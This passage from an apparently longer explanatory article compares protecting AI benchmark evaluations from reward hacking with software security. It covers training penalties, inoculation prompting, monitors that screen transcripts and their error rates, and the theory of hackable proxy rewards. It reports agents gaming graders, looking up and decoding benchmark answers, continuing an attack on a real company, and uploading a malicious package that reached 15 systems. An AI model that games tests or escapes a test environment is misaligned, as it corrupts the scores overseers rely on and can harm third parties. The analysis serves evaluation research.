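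Developers can also penalize cheating when they detect it. MIRI cites work by Alibaba's Qwen team in which monitoring and penalizing specific patterns of behavior reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The penalty applies only to detected exploits. The detector is itself a grader and can have flaws, and training may favor whatever cheating it misses.

In a third approach, inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable. Anthropic had found that models that learned to cheat also became far more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. With inoculation prompting, a model that uses an exploit is following its instructions, so training does not reward it for breaking a rule. MIRI considers this more successful than training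 on human feedback. But it is mainly a way to keep cheating from leading to worse behavior, and later research has found gaps in it.

Good behavior in one environment may also fail to carry over to another. Claude Opus 4.7 committed only one bypass in 200 runs of *SWE-Marathon*, but in Irregular's tests it attacked a real company and continued after concluding that the system was real. The situations differ because in the cybersecurity test the model was told to attack and that the environment was a simulation. Even so, a developer who had relied on its *SWE-Marathon* result would have badly underestimated the danger.

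Even if a rate of 0.5 percent did carry over, 1,000 runs would produce about five attempts to get around the rules. Five false passes would change a benchmark score by at most half a percentage point. But in a cybersecurity test with an open internet connection, a single attempt could harm another company. Training can therefore do much to protect a benchmark score, but it does not replace closing the connection.

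## What else separates defending an evaluation from defending software?

Besides being able to retrain the agent, evaluators have several advantages over people who defend software, and some disadvantages. How much each matters depends on whether a flaw only spoils a score or also lets an agent act outside the test.

### What evaluators control

An evaluation environment is often small. A grader may have 200 lines of code, while Firefox has millions, so one person can read the whole grader and there are fewer places for a mistake. This advantage shrinks when the environment includes or connects to other software, because it inherits that software's flaws. The container an agent works in usually holds most of an operating system, and the package proxy that agents used to reach Hugging Face was a closed-source commercial product.

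Evaluators also decide which models take the test, what the models can see and how often they run. An evaluator can limit a model to 100 attempts, which makes a rare exploit less likely to appear, but a browser maker can't limit attackers this way. Hiding the grader seems to help too. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on the HCAST tasks and more than 43 times as often on the RE-Bench tasks, where it could read the entire scoring function. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder and that the agents ran on different supporting software, so visibility may explain only part of the gap. Evaluators lose much of this control when they publish a benchmark, because anyone can then study the grader.

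An evaluator can put a repair into use faster than a software company, which has to wait for users to install it. The evaluator can correct the test and use the new version in the next run. But scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, so the evaluator has to test the older models again, and some of them may no longer be available. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, compared six AI models as detectors of reward hacking, and one of them, Grok 4.1 Fast, was withdrawn from the commercial service they were using before they had finished. A repair made quickly can also be a poor one, as BenchJack's second round of exploits showed.

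### New tests and stronger agents

Code tends to become safer with age because people keep finding and removing its flaws. Most evaluation environments don't last long enough to benefit. Wang and colleagues write that researchers released hundreds of benchmarks in two years and that new ones appear every month, each with its own way of isolating the agent and computing the score. A reviewer has to start over for every benchmark and every revision. When models reach near-perfect scores or the answers leak, evaluators switch to a new benchmark and lose the repairs made to the old one.

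The parts that many tests share can still mature. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing body within the US standards agency NIST, runs its evaluations on an open-source framework called Inspect. Repairing part of such a framework protects every test that uses it, though a flaw in that part would also affect them all.

People who attack software improve as well, and AI models now help them. But evaluators usually want to measure the newest model, and the designers of an environment could often test it only on weaker ones. A precaution that worked on those models may therefore fail later, even if the environment hasn't changed. MIRI describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the answers online and tried to decode them.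 It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. Encoding the answers protects them from a model that merely comes across the file, but not from one that recognizes the test and looks for the key.

More capable agents cheat more often in some studies but not in others. According to MIRI, Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Claude models, while SpecBench showed less reward hacking by more capable models. The results may differ because a more capable agent can solve more tasks honestly, and so has less need to cheat, but can also find ways to cheat that its predecessors could not.

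### Intended solutions and security rules

A typical security rule is that a program without administrator rights must never read a certain file. The computer can check every attempt, whatever the reason for it. In an evaluation, the rule is usually that the agent should solve the task in a way that demonstrates the skill under test, and whether it has done so depends on what the designer wanted to measure.

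Suppose an agent is asked to speed up a function that adds long lists of numbers. The agent notices that every list in the test has a power-of-two length, and it writes very fast code that works only for such lists. An engineer whose program produces only those lists would welcome the shortcut. Another engineer would call it cheating, because the code would fail in most other programs. They could agree on every fact in the transcript and still disagree about the score. The task's designer could have prevented the dispute by stating which lengths the code must handle, but only by thinking of the question beforehand.

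METR has met similar cases and calls the boundary of reward hacking "surprisingly ambiguous". In one task, agents often wrongly assumed that the environment contained the answers to some programming contest problems, and they wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the agents may have learned the habit by cheating in training, but it admits that trying to read answers that don't exist may not be cheating.

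In another task, METR had a written rule that the agent could use only a small set of operations from a machine-learning library. Agents often used forbidden ones, and the grader, which was bad at catching this, often gave them very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether the agents had broken the rule to raise their scores or had forgotten it, so it left the task out of its count. Those scores were invalid either way, because the agents had broken a written rule.

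NIST recommends putting clear rules in the prompt and standardizing what agents may do on each benchmark. But a prompt is a weak way to enforce a rule, because it works only if the agent complies. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks and compared prompts with and without a written validity rule. The seven agents took the shortcut in 21 to 79 percent of runs without the rule. Adding it lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62 to 38 percent. No other agent's rate fell by more than 9 points, and DeepSeek's rose from 51 to 59 percent. The margins of error are mostly 8 to 10 points, so only GPT-5.4 clearly improved.

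Security has some rules of this vaguer kind too. A hospital employee may have permission to open any patient's record and still break the rules by opening one out of curiosity. But rules that ignore motives and purposes can give software a lot of protection, and they often can't do the same for a grader.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Designers who can't write down exactly what they want have to use a proxy. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues sets strict limits on when a proxy is safe from hacking. Two rewards are hackable if some pair of behaviors, *π* and *π*′, comes out in opposite orders under the two:

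*J*₁(*π*) < *J*₁(*π*′) and *J*₂(*π*) > *J*₂(*π*′)

Here *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected totals under the proxy and the true reward.

One of their examples is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy awards 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean.

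The proxy that covers two rooms is safe only if the robot can't act at random. If the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic a random half of the time, it scores 0.5 on the proxy and its work is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it cleans only the attic, it scores 1 and its work is worth 1, so the worse behavior gets the higher score.

When random behavior is allowed, the theorem's only exceptions are a proxy reward equivalent to the true one, meaning it ranks all behaviors the same way, and a constant proxy. The theorem covers any environment with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It still holds when only behaviors that score close to the maximum are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones. But if the behaviors are limited to a finite list, and at least two of them differ in the situations and actions they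 produce, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it.

Designers can sometimes meet the theorem's condition by changing the environment instead of the formula. If the owner locks the kitchen, the proxy for the attic and bedroom ranks every remaining behavior just as the owner would, including the random ones. Moving a grader out of the agent's reach similarly leaves the scoring formula unchanged but gives the agent fewer ways to raise its score without doing the task.

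An agent will not necessarily hack a hackable proxy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict because it includes harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable if the robot could earn a low score while solving climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which covers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference behavior. Such a proxy is hackable if the behavior with the best proxy score does worse on the true reward than the reference does. An evaluator could use an ordinary honest agent as the reference and worry only about strategies that beat its score while doing worse work. A security rule doesn't have to rank behaviors, because it only has to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones.

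### Catching cheats after the run

The evaluator's greatest advantage seems to be the chance to check a run afterwards. An evaluator can cancel a score if someone finds that the model cheated, whereas a software defender can't take back a database that a thief has copied. CAISI has too many transcripts to read by hand, so it uses AI models to screen them. According to NIST, the screening found several kinds of cheating in old evaluation logs, and people then confirmed each reported case of successful cheating. Anthropic also found its agents' break-ins by searching old runs.

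*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) is an early test of such screening. It introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 and checked by three software engineers. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45 percent when it judged each transcript alone and 63 percent when it could compare several. The paper's stated measure is a macro F1 score, which counts false alarms as well as missed hacks, though the paper sometimes describes the 63 percent as the share of hacks detected. A cautious detector can score badly on this measure because it misses hacks. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms when judging transcripts alone but missed a great many hacks.

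The detectors had much more trouble with hacks that depend on meaning, such as using leaked information, than with mechanical ones, such as altering tests. They also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted the work. Detecting hacks is therefore much the same problem as designing an evaluation, since both require understanding what the task is for. Human reviewers rejected about a fifth of the generated transcripts, and did so more often for subjective kinds of hack. Deshpande and colleagues dropped the rejected transcripts, so the set probably contains fewer disputed cases than real evaluations do.

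The newer comparison by Quan and colleagues, from October 2026, had better overall results. They gave 5,021 responses and transcripts from six public collections to inexpensive models, and the best two classified more than 93 percent correctly. But the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two collections of long tool-use sessions, TRACE and METR's MALT, than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. These two collections are the closest to what an evaluator of agents has to read. They also differ from the others in their tasks and labels, so length may not be the cause.

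The results also suggest that a detector's instructions matter. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite correctly classified 82.5 percent of the transcripts in MALT and TRACE combined. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it must have classified at least about 68 percent of TRACE correctly. That is probably better than much stronger models did when Deshpande's team had them judge transcripts one at a time.

A useful way to compare detectors is to let each one wrongly flag 5 percent of clean runs and count the cheats it catches. METR (2025), which compiled MALT, reports that its best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of runs with reward hacking or deliberate underperformance. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), an AI judge caught 71 percent of the hacks on terminal tasks, while a small purpose-built detector caught 83 percent at roughly one ten-thousandth of the cost.

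Suppose a monitor catches 85 percent of cheats and flags 5 percent of clean runs. If agents cheat in 0.7 percent of runs, as o3 did on HCAST, then in 1,000 runs the monitor will catch about six of the seven cheats and flag about 50 clean runs. About nine out of ten flags will be wrong, but a person will have to read about 56 transcripts instead of 1,000.

This can keep a score usable even if the monitor misses some cheating. Suppose 1,000 runs include 500 honest passes, 100 passes by cheating and 400 failures. The raw score is 60 percent, but only 50 percent of the runs passed honestly. The monitor catches 85 of the cheats, and reviewers restore the honest passes it flagged by mistake. Fifteen cheats remain, so the corrected score is 51.5 percent.

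Monitors may do worse in practice than these figures, because researchers can test them only on cheats that somebody has noticed. METR found its natural examples through keyword searches, unusual scores and AI screening, so the test omits any cheat that escaped all three. For its June 2025 report, METR compared two search methods on the same runs. A check for unusually high scores found three cheats and an AI monitor found four, with two in common, so they found five in all. If the methods were independent, this overlap would imply a total of about six (3 × 4 ÷ 2). That estimate rests on very few cases, and the true total would be higher if both methods tend to miss the same kinds of cheat.

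A fall in detected cheating is also hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows what can happen when an evaluator does find the cheating. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. METR defined cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the environment or using disallowed strategies.

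How an evaluator treats cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on four and failing three. If the evaluator counts the cheats as failures, the success rate is 30 percent and the horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is three out of six, or 50 percent, and the horizon is exactly 16 hours.

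| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Counting cheats as failures assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have done them all. Discarding them is fair only if the model would have done about as well on those attempts as on the others.

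Cursor's study of SWE-bench Pro can be used to check these methods, because Cursor also tested Claude Opus 4.8 with the loopholes closed. The model's score fell from 87.1 percent to 73.0 percent. Counting the runs that retrieved the official fix as failures, which is METR's standard method, would have given about 32 percent, roughly 40 points too low. Discarding those runs would have given about 71 percent, which in this case is very close to the measured score.

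Sol's results may not follow the same pattern. Opus 4.8 often looked up fixes for bugs it could have solved itself. If an agent instead cheats mainly when it is stuck, as the models in Gui's tests did, most of the discarded runs would have failed without cheating, so discarding them makes the agent look too capable. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a horizon of this length, which helps explain why the top of the interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

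METR trusted none of the three numbers, so it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge whether Sol could fully automate AI research. It concluded that Sol could not. Reading the transcripts had revealed the cheating, but it could not show what the model would have done without cheating. To find out, METR would have had to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, and it mentions no rerun in its post.

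### Spoiled scores and damage outside the test

An evaluator can usually correct a spoiled score eventually by withdrawing it, repairing the test and running the model again. The correction may come too late for someone who has already relied on the score, for instance to decide whether a model is safe to release. Correction is also harder when the score was a training reward, because the model has already learned from it. MIRI says that OpenAI kept training its models while they were exploiting the package proxy, which reinforced their search for exploits. A developer has to train the model further or go back to an earlier version to undo that.

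Rerunning an evaluation can't undo what an agent has done to somebody else's computer. After Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package in a faulty test, Anthropic could discard the test result, but the owners of the 15 systems that ran the package still had to deal with the intrusion. Reading the transcripts afterwards helps an evaluator warn the victims and prevent a repeat, which is also about all a software company can do after a breach.

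The differences from software therefore have other effects when the aim is to contain the agent:

| Difference from software | Protecting a score | Keeping an agent inside the test |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is often small | easier | little help if the agent can reach large programs such as a package proxy |
| Evaluators control access and the number of runs | easier | easier |
| Repairs take effect at once | easier, after a rerun | easier for later runs only |
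| Evaluators can inspect runs and cancel scores | much easier, if they find the cheats | no help with damage already done |
| New environments keep appearing | harder | harder, unless tests share a well-tested sandbox |
| Agents keep improving | harder | harder |
| The intended solution is hard to write down | harder | mostly irrelevant, because the limits can be written as security rules |

The analogy with software security is weakest when only a score is at stake. A few cheats barely change a benchmark score, so finding a single flaw matters much less than it does in security, unless that flaw lets the agent cheat on most tasks. The evaluator can also try again, but no security rule can fully describe an honest solution.

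The analogy is much closer when an agent can escape the test environment. A single escape may be enough to cause harm. The barriers are security products such as firewalls and containers, which have the same kinds of flaws here as anywhere else. The evaluator can also state a precise rule, such as that no traffic may leave the test network, and check it without deciding what counts as cheating.

One flaw can belong to both categories. An open internet connection may let an agent look up an answer, which invalidates its score, or attack a stranger's server. Evaluators should therefore judge a flaw by the worst thing it lets an agent do, even if agents have only used it to cheat. An evaluator can reasonably start a run with a grader that may contain mistakes and look for cheats later, but has to test the network connection before the agent starts.
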